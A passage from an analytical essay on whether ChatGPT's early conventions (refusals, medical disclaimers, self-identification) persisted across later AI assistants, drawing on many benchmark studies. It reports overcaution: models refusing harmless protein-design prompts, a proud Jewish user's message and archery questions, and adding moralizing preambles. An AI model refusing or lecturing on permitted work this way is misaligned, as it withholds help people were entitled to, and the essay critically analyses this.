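The second stage is reinforcement learning, the same kind of scoring and adjustment that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, but with two reward models, which grade each answer from 0 to 1. One grades safety, *s*, which is 1 for an answer that fully respects the policy, 0 for a serious violation, and somewhere in between for a minor one. The other grades helpfulness, *h*. An answer can earn a high *h* directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering useful alternatives and a well-reasoned refusal. The final reward is the product of the two:

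*r* = *h* × *s*

Invented scores for four answers to a dual-use question show the effect. Full instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 1 × 0 = 0. A bare apology is safe but hardly helpful, so it might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. An answer with a little too much detail might get 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. General guidance with good alternatives might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, the highest of the four. Under refusal training, which rewarded a model for refusing correctly, the bare apology could have been the ideal response.

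OpenAI changed its policy on crime at the same time. The test is now whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The model may give a broad overview of well-known car theft methods if someone asks which ones thieves use. It should still refuse someone who says they want to blow up a building, even if they ask only for general information.

OpenAI compared the old and new methods on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use and had an AI model grade the answers. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. Because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many ways besides its safety training, Yuan and colleagues also trained a pair of models that differed only in their safety training. In this pair, safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on the rest,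 so some of GPT-5's advantage probably came from other improvements.

The gains in helpfulness were larger. On malicious prompts, the safe-completion model in the controlled pair scored more than one point higher on a four-point scale. But a bare refusal got the lowest score on that scale by definition, so a method designed to replace bare refusals was almost certain to score higher.

In a fairer test, human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts without knowing which model had written which and without seeing OpenAI's policy. They found GPT-5 more helpful in 56 percent of the comparisons and o3 in 32 percent, and rated 90 percent of GPT-5's answers and 85 percent of o3's safe. The difference in helpfulness was similar for the controlled pair, at 53 percent to 30 percent. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful,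 compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

OpenAI ran all these tests on its own models, but the reviewers' preference is clear enough to matter commercially. A company that kept the stock apology would give people an answer they liked less, with no gain in safety.

OpenAI was not clearly the first to move from outright refusals to answering within limits. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic had already reported a method similar in spirit in its February 2025 documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic trained that model to prefer answers that complied with its policy and were more helpful.

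### Complaints about preaching

OpenAI soon had to revise the new behavior as well. In March 2026 it updated ChatGPT's most-used model. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), users had complained that the previous version, GPT-5.2 Instant, sometimes refused questions it could safely answer, or sounded preachy about sensitive topics. The company said the update significantly reduced unnecessary refusals and toned down "moralizing preambles", but gave no figure for either.

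Its example is a request for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. GPT-5.2 Instant agreed to help, but explained at length that it could not do calculations aimed at hitting a real target. It offered to work with fictional numbers, write a simulator for a game, or teach the physics, and finally asked whether the question was about real archery. GPT-5.3 Instant said yes, asked for the bow's draw weight and the arrow's mass, and began with a simple formula.

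Like GPT-5's answer about fireworks, the older reply withholds the risky part, explains why and lists safer alternatives. OpenAI does not connect the two, but a method that rewards explanation and alternatives may well have encouraged these long preambles. If so, removing the stock apology created a new habit that users also disliked, and OpenAI changed course again within seven months of GPT-5's release.

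The change had some drawbacks. In its safety documentation for the model, OpenAI reported slightly worse results on graphic violence and violent crime, though with low statistical significance, and VentureBeat also noted declines on sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI released the model anyway, which suggests how much the complaints mattered to it.

Users' complaints pushed OpenAI further away from its early way of refusing. If users' expectations had locked in that approach, people would have objected when the company dropped it.

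### Do developers keep their habits?

Although ChatGPT itself was flexible, its followers might have copied its early caution and then kept it out of habit. Al Hasan and Biswas offer some support for the idea that habits last. In their May 2026 audit of 21 open-weight models, they conclude that refusal behavior is more stable within a model family than across families. They attribute this to how each developer trains its models to behave, rather than to the models' size or design.

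The main example comes from ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about demographic groups. Llama 2 refused 6.62 percent of the harmless statements and Llama 3.1 refused 8.61 percent, while Qwen stayed at around 3 percent across versions.

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, seem to contradict this. They asked models to rate how offensive a text was while answering as a member of some group, for example as a Black person or a Muslim. The larger of the two Llama 2 models they tested refused 87.36 percent of the time. Llama 3 8B refused 23.45 percent of the time, and Llama 3.2 3B just 0.10 percent. (The number before the B gives the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.)

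Six small models appear in both studies, which allows a direct comparison. The first four rows below come from Al Hasan and Biswas, and the last comes from Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues.

| Harmless prompts refused | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 1.5 7B | Qwen 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 6.62% | 17.08% | 8.61% | 3.24% | 2.67% | 3.32% |
| OR-Bench | 10.38% | 11.12% | 3.67% | 0.85% | 2.91% | 0.80% |
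| XSTest | 9.78% | 4.22% | 3.78% | 2.44% | 3.11% | 0.44% |
| BOLD (texts about groups, from Wikipedia) | 8.87% | 2.80% | 0.53% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| Rating offensiveness as a group member | 76.54% | 23.45% | 6.12% | 0.39% | 2.07% | 0.19% |

This comparison resolves most of the conflict. Llama's over-refusals fell between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 on every test except ToxiGen, the one Al Hasan and Biswas used to argue for stability. Even on ToxiGen the rate was hardly stable, since it more than doubled in Llama 3 before coming back down.

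The prompts also explain why the fall was so much steeper in the 2025 study. Llama 2 had two reasons to refuse in that study, because it had to speak as a member of a group and also judge offensive text. The judging seems to have been the bigger reason, since the larger Llama 2 model still refused about 75 percent of the time when it had no assigned identity. Some refusals described subjective judgments about content as inappropriate. Meta's later training apparently removed most of this reaction.

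ToxiGen prompts don't ask for a rating, but they repeatedly name groups, and Llama still sometimes refused prompts that did so. In one exchange from the audit, Llama 3 refused to respond to a harmless message from someone who was proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its response might seem discriminatory. The two studies also counted refusals differently, one with a phrase search and the other with AI judges, but this is unlikely to explain a fall of 70 percentage points.

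The results partly support the claim about families. In every row of the table, all three Qwen models refused less often than all three Llama models, even as Llama's rates fell. But this applies only to small models. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B refused 2.0 percent of the harmless ToxiGen prompts and 0.3 percent of those in OR-Bench, while Qwen 2.5 72B refused 3.4 and 0.3 percent. By then, Meta's habit of refusing harmless prompts had either faded or become indistinguishable from Alibaba's. Al Hasan and Biswas also compared only a few generations, and the difference in over-refusal between the families was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07).

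Google's Gemma models, by contrast, became more likely to refuse. On the offensiveness task, the first generation almost never refused, but the second generation's 9B model refused 13.18 percent of the time. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues were surprised, since they had expected newer models to improve.

The style in which a developer's models respond to users may last longer than the rate at which they refuse. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) examines what 60 models do when a user keeps pushing them. Whether a model warned the user, named the user's feelings or offered an alternative depended consistently on which company had made it. Ways of refusing differed by company less clearly, and only when the researchers pooled all the scenes that called for a refusal.

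### Claude and GPT move in both directions

Al Hasan and Biswas could not include ChatGPT or Claude because they tested only downloadable models. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared older and newer releases of both. Specialists wrote 726 prompts to provoke harmful answers. Human raters assessed each model's replies to these same prompts and marked generic refusals such as "I can't help with that".

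The share of ratings that recorded a stock refusal fell from 62.8 percent for GPT-4o to 0.4 percent for GPT-5, and from 12.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to about 1.4 percent for Sonnet 4.5. It rose between two Qwen models, from 31 percent for the older one to close to 40 percent for the newer.

GPT-5 replaced most of GPT-4o's stock refusals with other harmless replies, as one would expect from safe completion, though it was also somewhat less safe. Stock refusals and other harmless replies together made up 80.8 percent of the ratings for GPT-4o and 73.4 percent for GPT-5. Different people rated the two generations, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The paper's text also describes Claude as the model that refused most, but its table contradicts this.

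The older models are especially useful for judging whether other companies imitated ChatGPT. GPT-4o still relied heavily on the stock refusal, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 used it about a fifth as often on the same prompts. Evidently Anthropic either had not copied this part of ChatGPT's behavior closely or had already moved away from it. But Claude was not lenient in general. In an earlier test by David Noever and Forrest McKee, the same Claude model refused 73 percent of questions about controlled substances, while a model from the French company Mistral tried to answer all of them.

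Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, found a sharp rise in Claude's refusals in another specialized field, protein design. Their test has 141 prompts, in groups of three that set nearly the same task for different proteins. In one group, the task is to design a molecule that binds to a given protein: an ordinary human protein in the first prompt, one from the tuberculosis bacterium in the second, and a US-regulated bacterial toxin in the third. The researchers ran every prompt five times on each of 19 models.

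Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused exactly the same prompts, counting a prompt as refused if the model declined it in at least three of five attempts. Opus 4.7 refused all of those and 23 more, 21 of which concerned harmless human proteins. The refusal rate for such proteins rose from 33.3 to 76.6 percent. The earlier versions had already refused every request in the most dangerous group, so on this test Anthropic's change inconvenienced researchers without measurably improving safety.

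The change may have been in the software around the model rather than in the model itself. A company can also stop a request with a classifier, a separate program that screens what users send, or with a filter on the finished answer. For this reason, Weidener and colleagues describe their results as effects of Anthropic's whole service. In their study, 99.8 percent of Claude's refusals had the same stated reason, which looks more like a standard filter than a judgment of each case. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports a similar split for the later Opus 5, with a classifier accounting for 73.7 percent of its over-refusals on a difficult part of OR-Bench.

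Companies differ in how much they use service-level blocks. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which covers 16 models and 200 prompts, most OpenAI models and all the open-weight models never had a request blocked this way. If a separate classifier produces the refusal, the developer can change it without retraining the model, which makes an old convention even easier to abandon.

OpenAI's models also varied in how often they refused. Two months after the company advertised fewer refusals in everyday conversation, its GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 percent of the RefusalBench prompts about harmless human proteins. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini refused 4.3 percent. Even within one company, the refusal rate can depend more on the model and the subject than on the company's general attitude to refusing.

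### Would assistants refuse without ChatGPT?

Assistants' refusal rates have risen as well as fallen, sometimes within a few months, so no particular level of caution was locked in. The habits that have persisted mostly differ from one developer to another. This is evidence of path dependence within companies, but a norm that all developers had inherited from ChatGPT should have made them more alike.

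If ChatGPT set a lasting norm here, it must be the practice of refusing some requests, which nearly all assistants share. Weidener and colleagues included 15 additional prompts that explicitly sought to make something more harmful and gave no defensive or medical purpose. Eight of the 19 models refused these at least 95 percent of the time, and most of the others refused some.

But companies have good reasons to refuse dangerous requests whether or not ChatGPT came first. Yuan and colleagues justify refusals by the risk that people will use a model to harm themselves or others, and that risk comes with the technology. Fear of lawsuits is another reason. Anthropic's 2021 criteria called for polite refusals before ChatGPT existed. An EU commitment to list refusal topics has since given developers a further reason to have a refusal policy.

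Liability alone does not explain the pattern very well. Laws differ between countries, but Weidener and colleagues found no sign that American models refused more than Asian ones (*p* = 0.39). Their test was too small to rule out a moderate difference, though, and companies that sell worldwide can be sued in more than one country.

Three models fit neither explanation well. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2, the last from a Chinese company, each refused only one of 75 attempts at the prompts that deserved refusal. All three came out long after ChatGPT, when the public knew how it behaved, yet neither the public's expectations nor the fear of lawsuits had made their developers train them to refuse these requests. The finding applies only to biology, and the same developers' models may be stricter about other subjects.

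ChatGPT could still have influenced the way assistants refuse. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues searched for openings such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "as an AI", and found refusals in models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. Shared wording can suggest copying when the wording is arbitrary, but an apology is an ordinary way to refuse in English, and people writing training examples for any of these companies could have arrived at it independently. "As an AI" is more distinctive, but it concerns how an assistant describes itself more than what it declines to do.

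The practice of either complying fully or refusing outright also has an ordinary explanation. If Yuan and colleagues are right that it suited models with little ability to reason, then every developer had the same technical reason to start that way and could stop once its models improved. Warnings on medical answers also became rarer over these years, although they had inconvenienced users much less than refusals did.

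## Medical disclaimers: a convention that became rarer

A medical disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" usually comes with an answer, so it takes only a few seconds to read and users don't have to work around it as they did with refusals. If early conventions survive wherever they do not drive users away, this one should have survived. The idea predates ChatGPT, since Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2021 that an assistant should give sensitive advice with modesty, but ChatGPT was where most people first encountered an assistant that hedged.

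### The fall from 26.3 to 0.97 percent

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, compared models released over several years. They collected 500 questions that people commonly type into search engines and symptom checkers, 100 in each of five areas: symptoms and treatment, emergencies, drug safety and interactions, mental health, and test results. Between February and April 2025 they asked 17 models from OpenAI, xAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek every question three times. They also showed 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin images to models from all these companies except DeepSeek, with questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?"

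The researchers defined a disclaimer as an explicit statement that the model was not a licensed medical professional and that its answer was no substitute for professional advice. Advice to consult a doctor did not count. They looked for disclaimers by searching for phrases such as "I am an AI" and reviewing answers by hand.

| Models from | Average share of answers with a disclaimer | Rates of individual models |
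|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% | GPT-4 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 14.7%, Grok Beta 6% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2%, Claude 3 Opus 7.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5%, and six others |
| 2025 | 0.97% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8%, GPT-4.5 0%, Grok 3 0% |

Disclaimers were a familiar feature of early ChatGPT, but most of its medical answers did not include one. The 2022 figure comes from a single system, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and about three in four of its answers had no disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues questioned that model in 2025, so the figure does not record what ChatGPT told people in its first weeks. Wang, Chen and Sheng (2024) provide evidence from closer to that time in *Assessing ChatGPT as a Medical Consultation Assistant for Chronic Hepatitis B*. They questioned ChatGPT in English and Chinese in April 2023, five months after its release,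 and only 10.8 percent of its answers to clinical questions included a statement such as "I am not a doctor." The rate for GPT-4 was similar, at 13.1 percent.

How often a model included a medical disclaimer depended heavily on the subject. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7 percent of its answers on mental health but only 0.3 percent of those on drug safety and interactions. GPT-4's rate on mental health was 43.7 percent, and none of the 2023 models included disclaimers in answers about drug interactions or test results. Bad advice about mixing medicines can injure someone within hours, so a company trying to warn people of medical danger would be unlikely to leave out that subject. Sharma and colleagues suggest that companies' policies may have concentrated on emotionally sensitive topics.

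The decline was also uneven. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, had the highest rate, more than twice that of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without it, the 2024 average would be about 1.3 percent, so disclaimers had nearly disappeared from the other models by 2024, a year earlier than the averages suggest.

Disclaimers on medical images could disappear within months. When asked about mammograms, the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o included a disclaimer 11.7 percent of the time, the August version 1.7 percent, and the November version never. The overall average for images is less reliable. Sharma and colleagues report 1.05 percent for 2025, but Gemini 2.0 Flash still included a disclaimer for 68.8 percent of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images, which alone would put the average of the four 2025 models near 10 percent.

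### Mental health answers in 2026

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models in August 2026. They wrote 19 short case descriptions, on conditions such as depression and panic disorder, and worded each in three ways: as a clinician describing a patient, as a relative describing a loved one, and as a person describing their own condition. They followed each description with one of five questions. One was a general question about what the model would recommend, and the others were about medication, therapy, medical procedures and apps. Every model answered each of the 285 combinations three times, giving 35,055 responses.

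GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then classified 85 percent of the responses as advising the user to see a professional and 11 percent as including a disclaimer about the responding model's qualifications. People who checked 200 of the responses agreed fairly well with its labels for disclaimers. They were stricter about referrals, counting them in 74 percent of the sample, compared with GPT-5.6 Luna's 85 percent.

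The difference between 0.97 and 11 percent is not evidence that disclaimers recovered. The lower figure covers many kinds of medical question but only the four models from 2025. The higher one covers only mental health, where the early OpenAI models had disclaimed most, and a much larger group of models, some of them several years old. Flathers and colleagues also used longer prompts, a third of them in a clinician's voice, and counted a simple statement that the model was not a doctor or not qualified as a disclaimer.

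GPT-3.5 Turbo was in both studies, and its results suggest how much the method matters. It included disclaimers in 80.7 percent of its mental health answers in the 2025 study but in 13.0 percent of its responses in the 2026 audit. The audit's rate was only 12 percent even when the prompt came from the person with the condition. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, which covers hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, reports a much higher rate for GPT-4o, with disclaimers in 96.9 percent of the model's answers. Differences between studies are therefore weak evidence of change over time, and the firmest comparisons are between models given the same test.

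The audited models differed widely in how often they gave disclaimers. Twenty-one of them did so in fewer than 2 percent of their responses, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91 percent. Flathers and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model family or generation. They also call disclaiming a "house style", which fits Anthropic, whose nine models all stayed below 3 percent, but not Alibaba, whose rate was 45.0 percent for Qwen 3.7 Plus and 1.9 percent for Qwen 3.8 Max. Google's models varied nearly as much, from 47.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.4 percent for the later Gemini 3.7 Flash.

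Disclaimers seem to have returned at xAI. Grok 3 gave none in the 2025 study, but in the audit Grok 4.3 included them in 47.4 percent of its responses and Grok 4.6 in 28.5 percent. Differences in method probably do not explain the increase, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model in both studies, had a lower rate in the audit. However, one model is limited evidence for comparing the two studies, and the prompts may have affected Grok differently.

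### "I am not a doctor" and "see a doctor"

Sharma and colleagues counted statements about the assistant, such as "I am not a doctor," and deliberately left out advice to the user, such as "See a doctor." An answer can give that advice without the disclaimer, so their figures do not mean that assistants had stopped sending people to doctors.

Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, looked at both kinds of caution. In July 2025 they gave four models 227 real questions from patients who had described symptoms online and had not yet seen anyone about them. They then placed each answer on a five-step scale:

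1. It has no disclaimer and no advice to see a professional.
2. It has a general disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor".
3. It advises the patient to see a professional if the symptoms last or get worse.
4. It advises the patient to see a professional.
5. It advises the patient to see a professional urgently.

Of the 908 answers, 97 percent indicated that the patient should consult a medical professional. Grok 3, which had given no disclaimers on the questions from Sharma and colleagues, gave a plain or urgent referral in 89 percent of its answers. The scale records only the highest step each answer reaches, so it does not show how many of these referrals also included a disclaimer.

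OpenAI's models offer the clearest comparison in the 2026 audit because they all answered the same prompts. Across their generations, disclaimers disappeared while referrals to professionals hardly changed. GPT-3.5 Turbo referred people to a professional in 93.0 percent of its responses and included a disclaimer in 13.0 percent. GPT-5 still referred people in 88.7 percent, but none of its 855 responses included a disclaimer.

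Referrals were also common from the beginning. *The Potential of ChatGPT as a Self-Diagnostic Tool in Common Orthopedic Diseases* tested an early version of ChatGPT on common bone and joint complaints, and all but about 5.6 percent of the answers recommended medical care. Most of the recommendations were mild, and 12.8 percent of the answers used wording the researchers considered strong.

So the referral is an early convention that spread and lasted. It is much less certain that it lasted because ChatGPT made it familiar. Any developer has a reason to include referrals, because an assistant cannot examine a patient or write a prescription. The way models use referrals also suggests a practical purpose. All four models that Reis and colleagues tested gave firmer referrals when the symptoms were more urgent. In the audit, 95 percent of responses to patients and relatives contained a referral,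 compared with 66 percent of responses to clinicians. If the referral were merely an inherited formula, it would probably appear more evenly.

### Possible causes of the decline

Models became better at medicine as disclaimers became rarer, and greater accuracy may have made the warnings seem unnecessary. Sharma and colleagues found that models that interpreted the images more accurately disclaimed less often (*r* = −0.64). This is the only proposed cause supported by a measurement, but the correlation does not show that accuracy was responsible. Newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides accuracy, so the two trends would occur together even if neither affected the other. When Sharma and colleagues analyzed each type of image separately, the relationship was statistically significant only for mammograms. They also say they cannot tell which design changes caused the decline,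 because companies do not publish how these features work.

Developers may also have dropped disclaimers because they irritated users. OpenAI trimmed the caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 after complaints about its tone, but GPT-4.5 had already given no medical disclaimers when Sharma and colleagues tested it a year earlier. There is also some evidence that people want these warnings. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of how people respond to medical advice from chatbots, participants said they would like the chatbot to acknowledge its limits more explicitly. People who ask for a warning in a study may still find it tiresome in daily use.

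The same study suggests that disclaimers do little to protect people. They were only modestly and inconsistently associated with participants' willingness to seek a second opinion, and in some scenarios, including one about a rash, they made no difference. A company could therefore believe that dropping the disclaimer would reduce safety very little, though nothing published shows that any company reasoned this way.

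Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human interaction with AI at MIT, thinks competition is a likely motive. He told O'Donnell, in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, that people worry less about false medical advice when an assistant omits disclaimers, and so use it more. This is plausible, but it is an outside researcher's opinion about the companies' motives, and it fits the 2026 audit poorly. Alibaba and xAI compete for users too, and both were offering models that included disclaimers in around half of their responses or more. If disclaimers drove away many users, such models should have been rare.

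Disclaimers may also come and go as a side effect of updates that developers make for other reasons. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* reports that chatbots' warnings and refusals clustered around certain dates and certain products. The researchers concluded that the pattern had more to do with changes to the chatbots than with the complaints they had described. Such changes would explain the jumps between neighboring Qwen models better than a gradual rise in accuracy or steady commercial pressure does, but they don't explain why OpenAI's models have moved in one direction for so long.

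### Cheap to keep and cheap to drop

Whatever the cause, nothing prevented companies from dropping the disclaimer. Users had nothing to relearn when an assistant stopped saying "I am not a doctor", unlike typists who gave up QWERTY, and one company could drop the phrase without waiting for the others. No consistent, enforceable rule across countries required disclaimers in AI answers, according to Morton in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*. Companies could also keep warnings outside the answers. Flathers and colleagues point out that developers' terms of use already limit medical advice, and that notices inside the products warn against basing medical decisions on the answers.

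This weakens the idea that small habits are the most likely to last because users tolerate them. Users' tolerance removes one reason to change a convention without giving developers a reason to keep it. A keyboard layout stays the same until somebody changes it, but developers retrain their models every few months, and a habit that nobody depends on can disappear in the process without anyone deciding to remove it. Being first gave ChatGPT very little influence over whether later models, even OpenAI's own, kept a convention this easy to abandon.

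## Persona: why other assistants called themselves ChatGPT

Medical disclaimers disappeared even from OpenAI's own models, but ChatGPT's way of identifying itself appeared in competing assistants, which told users that they were ChatGPT or that OpenAI had made them. A company might copy a refusal policy because the policy is useful, but it gains nothing when its product claims to be a competitor's. A wrong name is therefore good evidence of ChatGPT's influence.

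### How a character passes from one model to another

The early ChatGPT often prefaced its answers with "as an AI language model". If another company's assistant later does the same, the phrase may have come from web text, distillation or deliberate imitation.

A model can pick up ChatGPT's persona from web text without its developer deciding to train on ChatGPT's replies. People posted those replies on forums, quoted them in articles and filled websites with them, and developers collect such pages for the first stage of training. If most of the AI conversations in a base model's training data are with ChatGPT, then "as an AI language model" is a good guess at how an assistant's reply will begin.

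Distillation is more deliberate. A developer sends a stronger model many prompts, saves the replies and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model learns the phrase along with the answers unless somebody removes it. In July 2026 nearly all the major American AI companies, though not Anthropic or Amazon, defended distillation in a public letter, quoted by SoylentNews, as "a widely used technique for model improvement, evaluation, and validation". OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless forbid customers to build competing models this way.

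Companies can also imitate ChatGPT deliberately, for example by writing its modest way of describing itself into their own guidelines and example conversations. Google imitated the whole product, according to *Differentiation and personality in AI models*, a July 2026 essay in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum. The company had a capable conversational model by 2021 but held it back to protect its search business, then rushed out a chatbot called Bard after ChatGPT succeeded. But no company would deliberately copy a competitor's name, so a model that calls itself ChatGPT probably picked that up from web text or distillation.

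### Early cases

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang et al., 2024) collects some of the first examples of assistants misidentifying themselves. Spark, an assistant from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to acknowledge that OpenAI had developed it, and directed a user to an OpenAI developer page. iFlytek denied that Spark was ChatGPT under another name and blamed widely used training data that contained OpenAI links. ByteDance's Seed also called itself ChatGPT. When users wrote in Chinese, Google's Bard and Gemini Pro claimed to come from the Chinese company Baidu.

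Li and colleagues then questioned 27 models and found that seven misidentified themselves. They also compared the models' answers to other questions. Versions of the same model answered alike, but each model that misidentified itself had its own pattern of answers. The researchers concluded that the cause was hallucination rather than copying, meaning that the models had made up a plausible answer. The test doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It shows that these models were not just relabeled copies of another model, but a developer could still have trained its own model on some of ChatGPT's replies, or on web pages full of them.

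Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tested models before and after their developers trained them to act as assistants. They used a program that repeatedly rewrites prompts to get around a model's official identity, and counted how often the model then claimed to be another known model.

| Attempts that produced a false identity | Base model | After assistant training |
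|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.1% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

Lee and colleagues interpret the higher figures for base models as a sign of more distillation. A simpler explanation is that a base model's answers are based only on its training text, which is full of other assistants' names, and that developers train it to give its own name later. Either way, the false identities were present before Alibaba and Meta trained these models as assistants, and that training removed most of them.

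The study also scored how closely each model's answers resembled GPT-4o's, on a scale from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10, almost as high as an earlier version of GPT-4o, which scored 4.24. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.74 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.63. Claude was already another source of false identities. Qwen-Max, Alibaba's closed model, often referred to Claude, while the open Qwen 2.5 models mostly referred to GPT.

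Developers have good reason to correct these mistakes. In a survey by Li and colleagues, a wrong name damaged people's trust in a model more than logical errors or inconsistent answers did. By September 2025 the largest companies had mostly fixed the problem in their newest models. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave the right family name in 314 of 320 trials. Models that did not reason before answering identified themselves less reliably.

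### The sweeps of 2026

A sweep in March 2026 tested many more models, 102 in all, using 32 short prompts in English and Chinese, such as "What is your name?" and "hello". The models had no system prompt identifying them, and each received 56 messages, including repeats. The author reports the number of models that named a different model at least once as 36 in one place and 38 in another. The count of models that always gave the right name, 64, is consistent with 38, since 64 and 38 add up to 102.

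Some models made far more mistakes than others. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale gave a wrong identity in 77 percent of its replies, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did so in 39 percent. Kimi K2.5 introduced itself as Claude in response to a plain "hi". Claude Sonnet 4.6 made mistakes only in Chinese, where it called itself ChatGPT in reply to one prompt and DeepSeek in reply to another.

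In August 2026, a larger sweep asked 190 models eight questions in eight languages, five times each, for 320 answers per model. About 60 percent of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but only about 8 percent of all answers contained one, and the median model gave one in less than 1 percent of its answers. Most of the wrong names were ChatGPT or Claude. Similarly, *STEMMA* (2026), which used prompts designed to confuse models about their identity, found that models that claimed another maker mostly named companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

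The 60 percent figure sounds more alarming than it is, because it depends on how many times someone asks. Suppose a model gives a wrong name once in every 300 answers on average. The chance that it does so at least once in *n* answers is

1 − (299/300)^*n*,

which is about 17 percent for 56 answers and 66 percent for 320. The share of models that slipped could therefore have risen between March and August even if no model had become more confused. The August sweep also used more languages, and language made a difference. Models made the fewest mistakes in English and the most in Japanese. The Qwen 2.5 models often gave wrong names in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese, which would make sense if Alibaba had taught them their name mainly in the languages it cared about most.

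Whether a model keeps giving the same wrong name is more informative than whether it ever gives one. When Kimi K2 and two of its successors misidentified themselves, they named Claude 95 to 100 percent of the time. The instruction-trained versions of OLMo, an open American model, were similarly consistent in naming ChatGPT. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88 percent of its answers, but those names covered more than a dozen identities. It seems to have had no settled identity, while Kimi and OLMo had each learned a particular one.

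### From Siri to ChatGPT to Claude

Both sweeps come with the same explanation of why nearly all early models said OpenAI had made them. When ChatGPT appeared, training data contained little other evidence of what a real AI assistant was like. If a developer trained a model to be "an assistant" without firmly teaching it who it was, the model defaulted to ChatGPT's identity. As other assistants became famous, text by and about them entered the training data, so later models had several characters to draw on, and the context could make one more likely. For example, a conversation in Chinese makes DeepSeek a more likely answer. Claude is now prominent enough to compete with ChatGPT as the default.

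A reader who commented on the March post, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, said that some models claim to be Siri or Alexa if they learned from text written before 2022 and their developers never gave them a name. If that is right, the default identity belongs to whichever assistant is most prominent in the training text, and being first only helps an assistant become prominent. Siri had a lead of about a decade over ChatGPT and still lost the position. In Arthur's model, a large enough lead secures the market permanently, but ChatGPT's lead shrinks as other assistants become famous and reduce ChatGPT's share of the text.

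Distillation may be the other reason for Claude's rise. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot from May to July. In July the White House also accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3. The Chinese government had earlier called such accusations groundless, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

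Kimi's consistent claims to be Claude fit these accusations but don't prove them. A reader of one study of the subject pointed out that a company distilling Claude can use a program to replace every "Claude" in the data with its own product's name. The reader also offered a more innocent explanation, that because Claude is an ordinary human name, a model may be more likely to write "I am Claude" than "I am ChatGPT".

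Researchers who test a model through its company's own service also can't be sure which model is answering. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek did something similar to some people who used its models through coding tools. A tester who asked one of these services for its name might have got the answer "Claude" because Claude was answering.

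### The name and the behavior

The sweeps counted only the names models gave themselves, so they don't show whether those models share ChatGPT's values. A model that says "I am ChatGPT" may refuse different requests than ChatGPT does and handle politics differently, while a model that gives its own name may have learned most of its behavior from ChatGPT.

In *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, Berczi and Kim (2026) gave seven models a one-line system prompt that assigned an identity, such as "You are Claude", and measured what changed. The results for two Chinese models were nearly opposite.

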